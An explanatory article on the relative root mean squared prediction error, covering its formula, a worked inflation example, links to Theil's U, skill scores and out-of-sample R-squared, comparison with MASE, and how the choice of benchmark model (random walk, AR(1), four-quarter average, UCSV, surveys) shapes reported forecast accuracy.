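# Relative RMSPE: measuring forecast accuracy against a benchmark model across horizons

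## What the relative RMSPE measures and why it is used

The relative root mean squared prediction error (relative RMSPE) compares the accuracy of a forecasting method with that of a simple alternative, the benchmark. It divides the typical size of the method's errors by that of the benchmark's errors on the same task. A value of 0.8 means that the method's typical error was 20% smaller than the benchmark's, and a value above one means that the benchmark did better. Macroeconomists routinely report the ratio for each forecast horizon when they test a new model of inflation, output or employment. Meteorologists, hydrologists and finance researchers use closely related measures under other names.

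### From one forecast error to a ratio

A forecast involves two dates. The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster makes it, using only data available then. The horizon, written h, is the number of periods between the origin and the target date. An economist who forecasts June's unemployment rate in March is working at a horizon of three months. Once the June figure comes out, the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

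$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$$

Here t is the origin, y the outcome and ŷ the forecast. A single error is weak evidence, because a poor method can be lucky once. Evaluators therefore collect the errors from n origins, all at the same horizon, and condense them into the root mean squared prediction error:

$$\text{RMSPE}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} e_{t+h}^2}$$

Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling and gives large ones extra weight. The square root returns the result to the original unit, a property that *Fast, effective, and coherent time series modeling using the sparsity-ranked lasso* (2022) cites when it adopts the measure. An RMSPE of 0.4 for an inflation forecast means errors of roughly 0.4 percentage points.

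Many papers write RMSE or RMSFE instead of RMSPE. RMSPE can also stand for root mean square *percentage* error, a different measure that divides each error by the outcome before squaring and so is undefined when an outcome is zero. Estima's *RATS 11.1*, the manual of an econometrics package, lists the percentage measure among its statistics.

The relative RMSPE is the model's RMSPE over the benchmark's:

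$$\text{relative RMSPE}(h) = \frac{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{model}}(h)}{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{benchmark}}(h)} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t e_{\text{model},\,t+h}^2}{\sum_t e_{\text{benchmark},\,t+h}^2}}$$

The number of forecasts cancels because both sums run over the same origins. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) apply this formula to 123 monthly US series at horizons from zero to twelve months. Horizon zero is the current month, whose figure is not yet out. Their model is a small neural network that learns first from simulated series. Their benchmark is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which predicts the next value from the current one. Its forecasts move back toward the mean at longer horizons.

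Suppose inflation was 2.0% last quarter, and a model and a random walk are each used to forecast it one quarter ahead, five times in a row. The random walk forecast is that inflation will stay at its last observed value.

| Quarter | Outcome | Model's forecast | Model's error | Random walk forecast | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
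| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The model's squared errors add up to 0.90, so their mean is 0.18 and its RMSPE is 0.424 percentage points. The random walk's squared errors add up to 1.62, which gives a mean of 0.324 and an RMSPE of 0.569 percentage points. The ratio is 0.424/0.569, or 0.745, so the model's typical error over these five quarters was about 25% smaller than the random walk's. However, the random walk's forecast was closer in the first quarter, and the two tied in the fourth. Using absolute errors instead of squared ones would raise the ratio to 0.77, because squaring gives more weight to the random walk's miss of 0.8.

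### What dividing by a benchmark achieves

The most obvious advantage of the relative RMSPE is that it has no units. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, examined annual predictions by American business forecasters for 1953–63. One set of forecasts, labeled F, had a root mean squared error of $8.84 billion for gross national product (GNP) and 4.65 index points for industrial production. Because the units differ, these errors don't show which variable was forecast better. Dividing each error by that of an autoregression on the same series gives ratios of 0.574 and 0.484, which are at least on a common scale.

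Scale causes a more practical problem when evaluators pool many series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe an example from the M-competition, a forecasting contest on 1,001 series. One analyst declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error, but a later re-examination found that just five of the series largely determined that ranking.

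Dividing by the benchmark's error also adjusts for how hard a series is to predict. Some series are nearly impossible to predict and others barely move, so the same error can be good for one series and poor for another. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) provides an example from the same body of business forecasts. Forecast set E missed GNP by about $16.7 billion in a typical year and consumer spending by about $10.0 billion. Consumer spending rose so smoothly in those years that an autoregression missed it by just $5.9 billion, compared with $15.4 billion for GNP. The relative errors were therefore about 1.09 for GNP and 1.69 for consumer spending, so the consumer spending forecasts were much worse relative to the autoregression, despite their smaller dollar error.

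The same reasoning applies to periods as well as series. In a calm decade every method's errors shrink, including the benchmark's, so the calm alone does not improve a model's ratio. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, notes that accuracy can rise simply because the weather became easier to forecast, and that a comparison with a reference forecast takes this into account.

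This adjustment is only as good as the benchmark, though, because difficulty enters the ratio only through the benchmark's errors. In Zarnowitz's study, Set E's GNP forecasts scored 0.68 against the last known level and 1.09 against a projection of the average past change. *ForeComp* (2026), a paper on software for forecast comparison, reports that the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey, clearly beat a no-change forecast of output growth but did about as well as autoregressions at the longer horizons. Because a relative RMSPE always compares two methods, it is close to meaningless unless the benchmark is named.

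Another reason to compare a forecast with a benchmark is cost. Mincer and Zarnowitz argued that the proper test of a forecasting method is its rate of return, the money value of its smaller errors divided by the expense of achieving them. They had neither figure, so they measured the payoff as the reduction in error compared with a cheaper method. Extrapolating a series from its own past was the natural choice because it is simple and quick and needs only data the forecaster already has. Their ratio ranks forecasts exactly as a rate of return would if the return is inversely proportional to the forecast's mean squared error and the cost is inversely proportional to the extrapolation's. This assumption is more convenient than plausible, but it is still fair to ask whether an elaborate model is worth its extra cost. If it cannot beat a regression with two coefficients, the extra spending has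 not given its users better point forecasts.

Comparison with a simple benchmark still matters for larger models. Carriero and colleagues trained theirs for about 28 hours on a graphics processor and retuned it for nine minutes at every monthly data release. Across the 123 series, the median ratio of its RMSPE to that of the AR(1) was 0.971 at one month and 0.995 at twelve, while the ratio for payroll employment at one month was 0.747. A central bank might consider the improvement for payroll employment worth the extra computation, but not the median improvement at twelve months.

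The ratio does not show how much an improvement is worth. Armstrong and Collopy point out that a relative measure treats a cut in error from 40 to 20 as equal to a cut from 20 to 10, or from 10 to 5, although the first may save a company far more money than the last. They judged relative measures the least useful for managerial decisions. The plain RMSPE, in units of stock, is more informative for someone deciding how much stock to hold, but a paper that reports only ratios omits it.

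### Theil's U and the meteorologists' skill score

The best-known ancestor of the relative RMSPE is the U statistic of the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. One version, which Armstrong and Collopy call U2 and trace to Theil's 1966 book, divides the root mean squared error of a proposed method by that of a random walk. U2 is therefore a relative RMSPE whose benchmark is always a random walk. Estima's econometrics package still computes it, separately for each variable and forecast step. It has not been widely used outside economics. Armstrong and Collopy cite an early 1980s survey of 145 academics and practitioners in which 2% preferred it.

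Zarnowitz's 1967 study used four benchmarks: the last level, the last change, the average past change, and an autoregression on five quarterly lags. In 1969, Mincer and Zarnowitz named the autoregressive comparison the relative mean square error and described Theil's index as the special case in which the benchmark is the most naive extrapolation possible. On their scale, a good forecast lies between zero and one, and six of the nine sets of annual forecasts they tabulated fell in that range.

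They also found that forecasts can contain useful information even when the ratio is above one. A forecaster may predict too low every year or exaggerate every swing, and regressing outcomes on forecasts can correct both errors. After this correction to both the forecasts and the extrapolations, set E's relative mean square error fell from 1.18 to 0.82 for GNP and from 2.86 to 0.38 for consumption. The consumption forecasts were informative but consistently much too low. The corrected figures somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because the regression was fitted to the same eleven years used to score the forecasts.

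Zarnowitz in 1967 divided root mean squared errors, whereas Mincer and Zarnowitz divided mean squared errors, so ratios from the two studies cannot be compared directly. For the same Set F forecasts of GNP, the ratio to the autoregression is 0.574 in the first study and 0.330, or 0.574 squared, in the second.

Meteorologists developed the same comparison separately. They define accuracy as the agreement between forecast and observation, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The usual references listed in *Forecast verification* are random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation, the economist's random walk) and climatology (the long-run average for the place and season). Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error*, used the mean squared error to define several skill scores with different climatological references, and tested them on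 operational forecasts of rain probability and minimum temperature.

### Converting between the ratio, a skill score and R-squared

A skill score turns the scale around so that higher is better. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) gives the general form. Let L be the average loss of the forecasts under study, and let L with the subscripts "ref" and "opt" be the loss of the reference and of the best possible forecasts. Then

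$$\text{skill} = \frac{L - L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{opt}} - L_{\text{ref}}}$$

which is the share of the distance from the reference to perfection that the forecasts cover. A perfect forecast has a squared error of zero, so with squared errors the formula shrinks to one minus a ratio of losses. Writing r for the relative RMSPE,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}}} = 1 - r^2$$

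where MSE is the mean squared error, the RMSPE before the square root. In the inflation example r was 0.745, so the mean squared ratio is 0.556 and the skill score 0.444. Hydrologists know the squared-error version as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, with the mean of the observations as the reference.

| Relative RMSPE (r) | Ratio of mean squared errors (r²) | Skill score (1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.438 |
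| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.05 | 1.103 | −0.103 |
| 1.20 | 1.440 | −0.440 |

If the model's typical error is smaller than the benchmark's by a small fraction d, its mean squared error is smaller by 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d², which is almost 2d. A ratio r of 0.95 therefore means that typical error is 5% lower and mean squared error is about 10% lower. Both figures are correct, so an author who wants an improvement to look bigger can report the second. Some authors calculate skill from the root, as 1 − r, so a "skill of 5%" and a "skill of 10%" may describe the same forecasts.

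Converting RMSPE ratios to reductions in mean squared error makes results from different literatures comparable. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026), which forecasts from the text of news coverage, reports ratios between 0.64 and 0.77 for GDP growth against a random walk, equivalent to reductions of 59% and 41%. Carriero and colleagues found a one-month median ratio of 0.971, equivalent to a reduction of just under 6%.

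In finance this comparison is called out-of-sample R-squared, and the usual benchmark is the historical mean, the average of all returns up to the forecast origin. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses it to test a standard list of financial predictors one at a time. Only the dividend–price ratio showed robust predictive power out of sample. All the others had a negative out-of-sample R-squared, meaning a relative RMSPE above one.

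R-squared can be negative when it is calculated out of sample, although in ordinary regression it runs from zero to one and measures the share of variance that a fitted line explains. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, explain the negative values by treating the statistic as a comparison of two predictive models, one of which ignores all the predictors and always predicts the average. Out of sample, the model that uses the predictors can do worse than the average by any margin, so R-squared has no lower limit, but it cannot exceed one.

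The formula 1 − r² converts a ratio into an R-squared only if both use the same benchmark, and definitions of R-squared differ in which average they use. Hawinkel and colleagues use the average of the data available for training, while the 2022 paper on the sparsity-ranked lasso uses the average of the test observations themselves. No forecaster could have known the test-period average at the time, and no other constant forecast has a smaller squared error on those observations, so it is a somewhat harder benchmark to beat. An R-squared of zero against the test-period average therefore means a ratio of one or a little less against the historical mean. Neither version converts into a ratio against an AR(1) or a random walk. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that a reference more sophisticated than a constant is often advisable.

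### Scaled errors, and the case against relative measures

The main rival to the ratio comes from Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They wanted one measure that would work on every kind of series, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It also divides by a naive forecast's errors, but takes them from elsewhere:

$$\text{MASE}(h) = \frac{\text{mean of } |e_{t+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

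The denominator is the average absolute one-step error of the random walk forecast within the training data, the T observations before the forecasts begin. Using absolute errors is a minor difference from the relative RMSPE. The more important difference is that the denominator is the same at every horizon.

If a series is a random walk with independent steps of variance σ², its change over h periods has variance hσ², so the typical error of a no-change forecast grows with the square root of h. At twelve months it is about 3.5 times the one-month error. The random walk forecast therefore has a scaled error of about 3.5 at twelve months, although its relative RMSPE against itself is one at every horizon. Hyndman and Koehler interpret a scaled error of 2 as errors about twice the size of in-sample one-step naive errors. That would be very poor at one month, but at twelve months on this series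 it would be more than 40% lower than the random walk's scaled error. A long-range forecast with a scaled error above one can therefore still be more accurate than the naive method, and when scaled errors rise with the horizon, the increase combines the model's decline with the ordinary growth of uncertainty.

The training period may also have been more or less volatile than the forecast period, and MASE does not adjust for this. The documentation page for *relative loss* in aeon, a software library for time series, explains that this measure is scaled by the benchmark's loss, whereas MASE is scaled by the training data. The page recommends relative loss for surveys and third-party forecasts, whose training data outsiders cannot see.

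MASE still has merits. It can be computed from a single forecast, and Franses (2015) found in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that it fits the standard statistical tests of equal accuracy, unlike several other criteria.

Hyndman and Koehler made two objections to different kinds of comparison with a benchmark. One concerns relative errors, which divide the model's error by the benchmark's separately for each forecast. These ratios have an undefined mean and an infinite variance because the benchmark's error will sometimes be almost zero. For example, if the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean.

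This objection is sound, but it does not apply to the relative RMSPE, which averages the squared errors before dividing once. In the inflation example, the five separate ratios of absolute errors are 3.00, 0.67, 0.75, 1.00 and 0.33. Their average is 1.15, which would rank the model below the random walk, but only because the random walk missed by just 0.1 in the first quarter. If that miss were 0.01 and the other errors stayed the same, the average of the ratios would rise to 6.55, while the relative RMSPE would rise only from 0.745 to 0.748. Hawinkel and colleagues make the same distinction for R-squared, between pooling all squared errors before dividing and averaging a separate R-squared from each portion of the data.

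Their other objection does apply to the relative RMSPE. A relative measure requires several forecasts of the same series, and Hyndman and Koehler had in mind forecasting competitions, where each method often forecasts a series from a single origin. With one origin and one horizon, each sum in the formula has only one term, and the relative RMSPE becomes a single ratio of the kind that has no mean. Using more origins solves this problem. Carriero and colleagues have around 300 for each series, which is why the measure suits macroeconomists but often doesn't suit the organizers of competitions.

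The denominator can still be zero in principle, for example when a price fixed by the government stays constant throughout the test and the random walk forecasts it perfectly. A more likely problem is a benchmark that is almost perfect, which can push one series' ratio far above one even when the errors are too small to matter. Carriero and colleagues report medians across series partly to guard against this. Averaging ratios over many series also brings back the first objection in a milder form, because each series contributes its own ratio.

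## Choosing the benchmark model

Pincheira and Medel (2015), in *Forecasting Inflation with a Simple and Accurate Benchmark*, say that evaluating a new forecasting method requires a measure of accuracy, an adequate statistical test and "a good enough benchmark". A reasonable standard for "good enough" is the forecast a competent user would use without the new model. All the usual candidates except surveys use only past values of the series.

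| Benchmark | Forecast | Hard to beat when | Easy to beat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | Average of all values up to the origin | Values scatter around a stable level | The level drifts or shifts |
| Random walk | Last observed value | Changes are close to unpredictable | The series is noisy, trending or seasonal |
| Four-quarter average | Average of the last four quarters | Noise hides a slowly moving level | The latest value holds most of the information |
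| Seasonal naive | Value from the same season one cycle earlier | The seasonal pattern is strong and the history short | The data are seasonally adjusted |
| AR(1) | A point between the last value and the mean | The mean and the persistence are stable | The mean has shifted |
| Autoregression with chosen lag length | Weighted sum of several recent values | The history is long and the dynamics are rich | The history is short |
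| Unobserved-components model | Estimate of the current trend | The trend moves and the noise varies | The series returns to a fixed mean |
| Survey | Average or median of professional forecasts | Judgment and fresh news matter | Few forecasters follow the variable |

### The mean, the last value and the averages in between

The historical mean gives every past observation the same weight, while the random walk forecast puts all the weight on the latest one. Which of them is harder to beat depends on how persistent the series is. Suppose that a series follows an AR(1) with a constant mean, a persistence coefficient φ between 0 and 1, and shocks of variance σ². A forecaster who knows this process misses next period's value only by the new shock, so the mean squared error is σ². The mean squared error is σ²/(1 − φ²) for the historical mean and 2σ²/(1 + φ) for the random walk. The relative RMSPE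 of the best possible one-step forecast is therefore

$$\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\ \text{ against the mean, and }\ \sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{2}}\ \text{ against the random walk.}$$

| Persistence (φ) | Best forecast against the mean | Best forecast against the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The random walk and the mean are equally hard to beat at φ = 0.5. On pure noise (φ = 0), a constant forecast has a relative RMSPE of 0.71 against the random walk, even though it explains none of the variation. At φ = 0.98, the best possible model's error is only half a percent lower than the random walk's, but 80% lower than the mean's.

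The historical mean is a suitable benchmark for stock returns, which have little persistence, but it makes forecasts of persistent series look far too good. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, simulated 200 random walks, for which no forecast can beat the last value, and had a program choose among ten models for each. The chosen model had an R-squared of at least 0.5 in the test period for 92% of the series in one set of 100 and 95% in the other. The median R-squared was 0.84, equivalent to a relative RMSPE of 0.40 against a constant forecast. These models had only tracked the level of the series, which a random walk forecast does at least as well.

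A random walk forecast, which repeats the last value, does badly when a series trends. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated growth along an S-shaped curve. With 48 observations, the random walk's error was 5.65 times that of the best method. Adding a drift term, which continues the average past change, helps with such series, but it is a poor idea for inflation. Pincheira and Medel leave the drift out of their models because it would make long-range inflation forecasts rise or fall without limit.

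Economists who forecast inflation often use an average of recent values as the benchmark. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian tested models based on the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation, against a naive forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last year. None of three sets of Phillips curve forecasts was more accurate over a period of about 15 years. The forecasts started in 1984, and accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* (2002). The naive forecast ignores unemployment, so this evidence suggests that the Phillips curve added nothing useful.

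With quarterly data, the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast is usually written as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(y_t + y_{t-1} + y_{t-2} + y_{t-3}\right)$$

and is the same for every horizon. Averaging removes noise at the price of reacting more slowly. If quarterly inflation were pure noise around a fixed mean, the four-quarter average would have a one-step RMSPE 21% below that of the plain random walk. If inflation really were a random walk, the average would lag behind it and have an RMSPE 37% higher. Actual inflation has both a moving level and a good deal of quarterly noise, so the average is often the harder of the two to beat.

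Duncan and Martínez-García (2018), in *New Perspectives on Forecasting Inflation in Emerging Market Economies*, compared the four-quarter average with nine other models in 14 countries, at horizons from one to 12 quarters. The other models included autoregressions, Phillips curves with exchange rates and commodity prices, and a model whose coefficients change over time. The average generally had the lowest RMSPE, although the difference was statistically significant only in some cases. They attribute this result to large shifts in inflation in these countries, many of them caused by changes in monetary policy. After a shift, a four-quarter average stops using data from the old regime within a year, whereas a regression fitted to decades of data continues to use them.

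An unobserved-components model uses the data to estimate how much averaging to do. It treats each observation as the sum of a trend and temporary noise, estimates both, and uses the latest estimate of the trend as the forecast for every horizon. The estimate averages over many past periods when noise is large relative to movements in the trend, and stays close to the last value when the trend moves a lot. In 2007 James Stock and Mark Watson proposed a version for US inflation, known as the unobserved components with stochastic volatility (UCSV) model, in which the size of the shocks varies over time, so the amount of averaging can change too.

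*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019) argues that neither the UCSV model nor the random walk suits inflation that returns to a stable mean, as it says US inflation did after 1990. Even so, the UCSV model's average RMSPE across the paper's horizons was 0.82 of the random walk's, slightly better than the 0.84 of an autoregression. The practical drawback is that the UCSV model requires simulation-based estimation and assumptions about the likely size of the shocks, so two researchers may get slightly different denominators from the same data.

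### Seasonal naive forecasts

The seasonal naive forecast for next December is last December's value. It is a natural benchmark for unadjusted monthly data such as retail sales or electricity demand, and it needs only one year of history.

Ebrahim and colleagues found that the simplicity of the seasonal naive forecast can be an advantage. They simulated monthly series with a seasonal pattern and gave each method 24 observations, or two cycles. AutoETS, a program that chooses among exponential smoothing models, had a mean scaled error of 3.03, even though a model of that type had generated the data. The seasonal naive forecast scored 1.14. With so little data, AutoETS never selected a seasonal model, whereas the seasonal naive forecast does not require estimating a seasonal pattern. TimesFM-3, a Google model pretrained on many time series to forecast new ones without further training, scored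 1.15. The relative error of TimesFM-3 was therefore 0.38 against AutoETS and 1.01 against the seasonal naive forecast. An evaluator who chose AutoETS on the assumption that the more sophisticated benchmark would be harder to beat would have obtained a very flattering result for TimesFM-3.

The seasonal naive forecast is seldom a serious benchmark for headline macroeconomic series, because most of them are seasonally adjusted. Adjustment removes the seasonal pattern that the forecast is meant to repeat, so the forecast only reproduces an out-of-date value.

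### Why macroeconomists usually choose an autoregression

An AR(1) forecast can be written as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \mu + \varphi^h (y_t - \mu)$$

where μ is the mean. With φ = 0 this is the historical mean, and with φ = 1 it is the random walk. The estimated coefficient places the forecast somewhere between the two according to how persistent the series has been, so a researcher with 100 different series can use the same benchmark for all of them. That is hard to do with either extreme.

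An autoregression is also a useful benchmark because many of the models economists propose are autoregressions with something added. A Phillips curve regression, for instance, typically combines past inflation with unemployment. Dividing its RMSPE by the autoregression's measures how much adding unemployment improves the forecast, whereas a comparison with a random walk also includes any gain from the autoregressive part. Other researchers can easily reproduce the benchmark because it requires only least squares.

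One chapter of the *Handbook of Economic Forecasting* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2013) uses an autoregression as the benchmark to test whether traditional macroeconomic variables help to predict inflation and output growth four quarters ahead. The results were broadly similar with a random walk as the benchmark, so the choice does not always matter. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) reviewed 15 years of research and concluded that Phillips curve forecasts were sometimes better and sometimes worse than a good univariate benchmark, which uses only the history of the series itself. They specified that a good benchmark had to be better than a naive forecast.

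The autoregression's main weakness is that it forecasts a return to a long-run mean, which may be out of date. If inflation averaged 6% for most of the estimation period and then settled at 2%, an autoregression will keep forecasting a rise toward 6%. The four-quarter average does not have this problem because it uses only the past year's inflation, which helps explain its success in emerging economies.

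More lags can capture richer dynamics, such as a rise that continues for two quarters before fading. Researchers often choose the number of lags with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes each extra coefficient. But choosing the number of lags and estimating more coefficients both add error. Duncan and Martínez-García found that an autoregression with four lags forecast less accurately than one with two. Ebrahim and colleagues measured the error added by the choice itself, using AutoARIMA, a program that selects among autoregressions extended with differencing and past shocks. On three simulated processes with 24 observations each, AutoARIMA's error was 9.9% to 13.9% larger than that of a version given the true number of lags.

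The definition of the target also affects how well an autoregression forecasts. Pincheira and Medel forecast year-on-year inflation, the percentage change in prices over the previous 12 months. The monthly change in this rate is approximately the latest month's inflation minus inflation in the same month a year earlier. A one-off jump in prices therefore raises the annual rate immediately and lowers it by about the same amount 12 months later. An AR(1) has no term for this later fall, even though it is predictable.

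Six of the ten models in Pincheira and Medel's family have such a term. Forecasts from the family had lower RMSPEs than 13 standard univariate benchmarks at short horizons in 11 of 12 countries, with Colombia the exception. At longer horizons the results were mixed. A modest gain over an AR(1) for year-on-year inflation may only reflect this arithmetic.

### Surveys of professional forecasters

For inflation, surveys are probably the most demanding benchmark. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared many traditional and recent forecasting methods and found that judgmental survey forecasts beat model-based ones, often by a wide margin. They also tested a very simple rule that starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly toward the survey's long-run forecast. This glide path came close to the surveys and did about as well as the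 models or better. Since the rule doesn't model the path in between, the advantage of surveys seems to come largely from accurate estimates of current inflation and of where it is likely to settle.

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) also found that surveys forecast US inflation more accurately than time-series models, Phillips curve regressions and models based on interest rates. Duncan and Martínez-García found that in most of the emerging economies they studied, forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics had RMSPEs similar to or lower than those of the four-quarter average, though over a shorter period. They suggest that professional forecasters can use judgment to recognize a structural shift that a mechanical rule reflects only gradually.

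Survey forecasts are less common as benchmarks than autoregressions because they cover few variables, at fixed dates and horizons, and researchers cannot rerun them for a past year or a different price index. Respondents may also have seen news that was not in the model's data. A survey is the right benchmark when the question is whether to use a model instead of an existing forecast. The Dallas Fed, for example, describes research that compares Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts with private ones to test whether the staff have information that private forecasters lack, which a comparison with an AR(1) would not show.

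### The same forecasts against different benchmarks

Gogas's results for the monthly US unemployment rate show how much relative RMSPE can depend on its denominator. The forecasts start from 185 origins between April 2010 and August 2025, a period that includes April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. The one-month-ahead errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Forecast | RMSPE | Ratio to random walk | Ratio to seasonal naive |
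|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.824 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.984 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.968 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| AutoETS | 0.862 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Random forest (MLForecast) | 0.817 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

AutoARIMA's typical error was 17% larger than the random walk's and 51% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. Only the first comparison is informative, because this unemployment series is seasonally adjusted and the seasonal naive forecast for next month repeats a value that is 11 months old. At a horizon of 12 months, the two benchmarks are identical because the latest value is also the value from one year before the target month. Both have an RMSPE of 2.000 at that horizon, and AutoARIMA's relative RMSPE is 1.40 against either.

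Changing the benchmark never changes the order of the models at a given horizon, because relative RMSPE divides all their errors by the same number. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, is first in both columns. The choice of benchmark does change how far each ratio is from one, and therefore whether a model appears worth using.

A reader can often make this switch without the original errors. If a table gives both the model's ratio and the new benchmark's ratio to the old benchmark, dividing the first by the second re-bases the result:

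$$\frac{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{model}}/\text{RMSPE}_{\text{old}}}{\text{RMSPE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSPE}_{\text{old}}}$$

For AutoARIMA this gives 1.17/2.41, or 0.49. Both ratios must refer to the same series, horizon and forecast origins.

Re-basing is useful for the inflation study by Medeiros and colleagues, who used the random walk as the denominator throughout. They forecast US consumer price inflation from 1990 to 2015 with machine learning methods that could draw on 508 potential predictors. The first column below shows their ratios to the random walk for inflation over the next 12 months as a whole, and the other two columns show the re-based ratios.

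| Forecast of inflation over the next 12 months | Ratio to random walk | Ratio to autoregression | Ratio to UCSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| UCSV | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| LASSO | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Random walk | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Factor model | 1.17 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Autoregression | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The random forest beats all three benchmarks, but whether the other two methods succeed depends on the benchmark. The factor model, which condenses many series into a few common components, is 4% better than the autoregression but 17% worse than the random walk. The LASSO, a regression that discards weak predictors, is 20% better than the autoregression but 8% worse than the UCSV model. A paper that reported only the comparison with the autoregression, in the middle column, could present all three methods as successful.

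The autoregression's poor result here is surprising, because it beat the random walk for each individual month, with a ratio of 0.75 for the month a year ahead. Part of the explanation is that "random walk" meant two different forecasts. For a single month it was the latest month's inflation, which is very noisy. For the next 12 months it was inflation over the previous 12, the forecast Atkeson and Ohanian used, which averages out most of the noise. Another likely reason is that the autoregression's estimation windows reached back about 30 years or more and so included the high inflation of the 1970s. If that made its forecasts slightly too high every month, the bias would have accumulated over the year while the random monthly errors partly cancelled.

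For single months, a simple autoregression also achieved much of the machine learning gain over the random walk. At month 12, the random forest's ratio is 0.68 with the random walk as the benchmark and 0.91 with the autoregression. The improvement falls from 32% to a still worthwhile 9%.

### Medians cannot be re-based

The division is valid for a single series but not for medians across series. The median ratios for two methods generally come from different series, so their denominators do not cancel. A made-up example with three series shows how large the error can be.

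| Series | Model / random walk | Seasonal naive / random walk | Model / seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| Median | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The model does worse than the seasonal naive forecast on two of the three series, and the median of the per-series ratios is 1.14. Dividing the two medians instead gives 0.80, which wrongly suggests that the model is typically 20% better.

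For 59 monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition, Gogas reports median ratios to the random walk one month ahead of 0.77 for AutoARIMA and 1.44 for the seasonal naive forecast. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.53, but the median of AutoARIMA's ratio to the seasonal naive forecast could be higher or lower, and finding it requires the results for individual series. For the same reason, the median of 0.971 that Carriero and colleagues found against an AR(1) cannot be converted into a median against a random walk. Arithmetic means of ratios have the same problem, but geometric means can be converted by division because the geometric mean of a ratio equals the ratio of the geometric means.

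### Naming the benchmark after seeing the results

Because so many benchmarks are defensible, a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can often find one that the new model beats. Readers could not detect this search from the published ratio. Choosing the strongest competitor after seeing the results is much more honest, but it also distorts the comparison.

Suppose ten benchmarks are equally accurate in the long run, and chance shifts each one's RMSPE in a particular test by about 3% in either direction, independently of the others. On average, the lowest of the ten RMSPEs will be about 4.6% below the long-run level and the highest about 4.6% above it. An equally accurate new model would then have a relative RMSPE of about 1.05 against the best benchmark and 0.96 against the worst. Real benchmarks tend to miss the same shocks, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't change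 its direction.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?*, forecast the price of European carbon allowances one to five trading days ahead. Over 169 origins, their forecast had a lower RMSPE than all 14 benchmarks at every horizon. For their significance tests, they compared it with the most accurate benchmark at each horizon, which was a different method every time, from a nearest-neighbor forecast at one day to a neural network called Informer at five. The tests rejected equal accuracy at three and four days, with p-values of 0.032 and 0.019, but they warn that these p-values are not adjusted for having selected the benchmark on the final test data.

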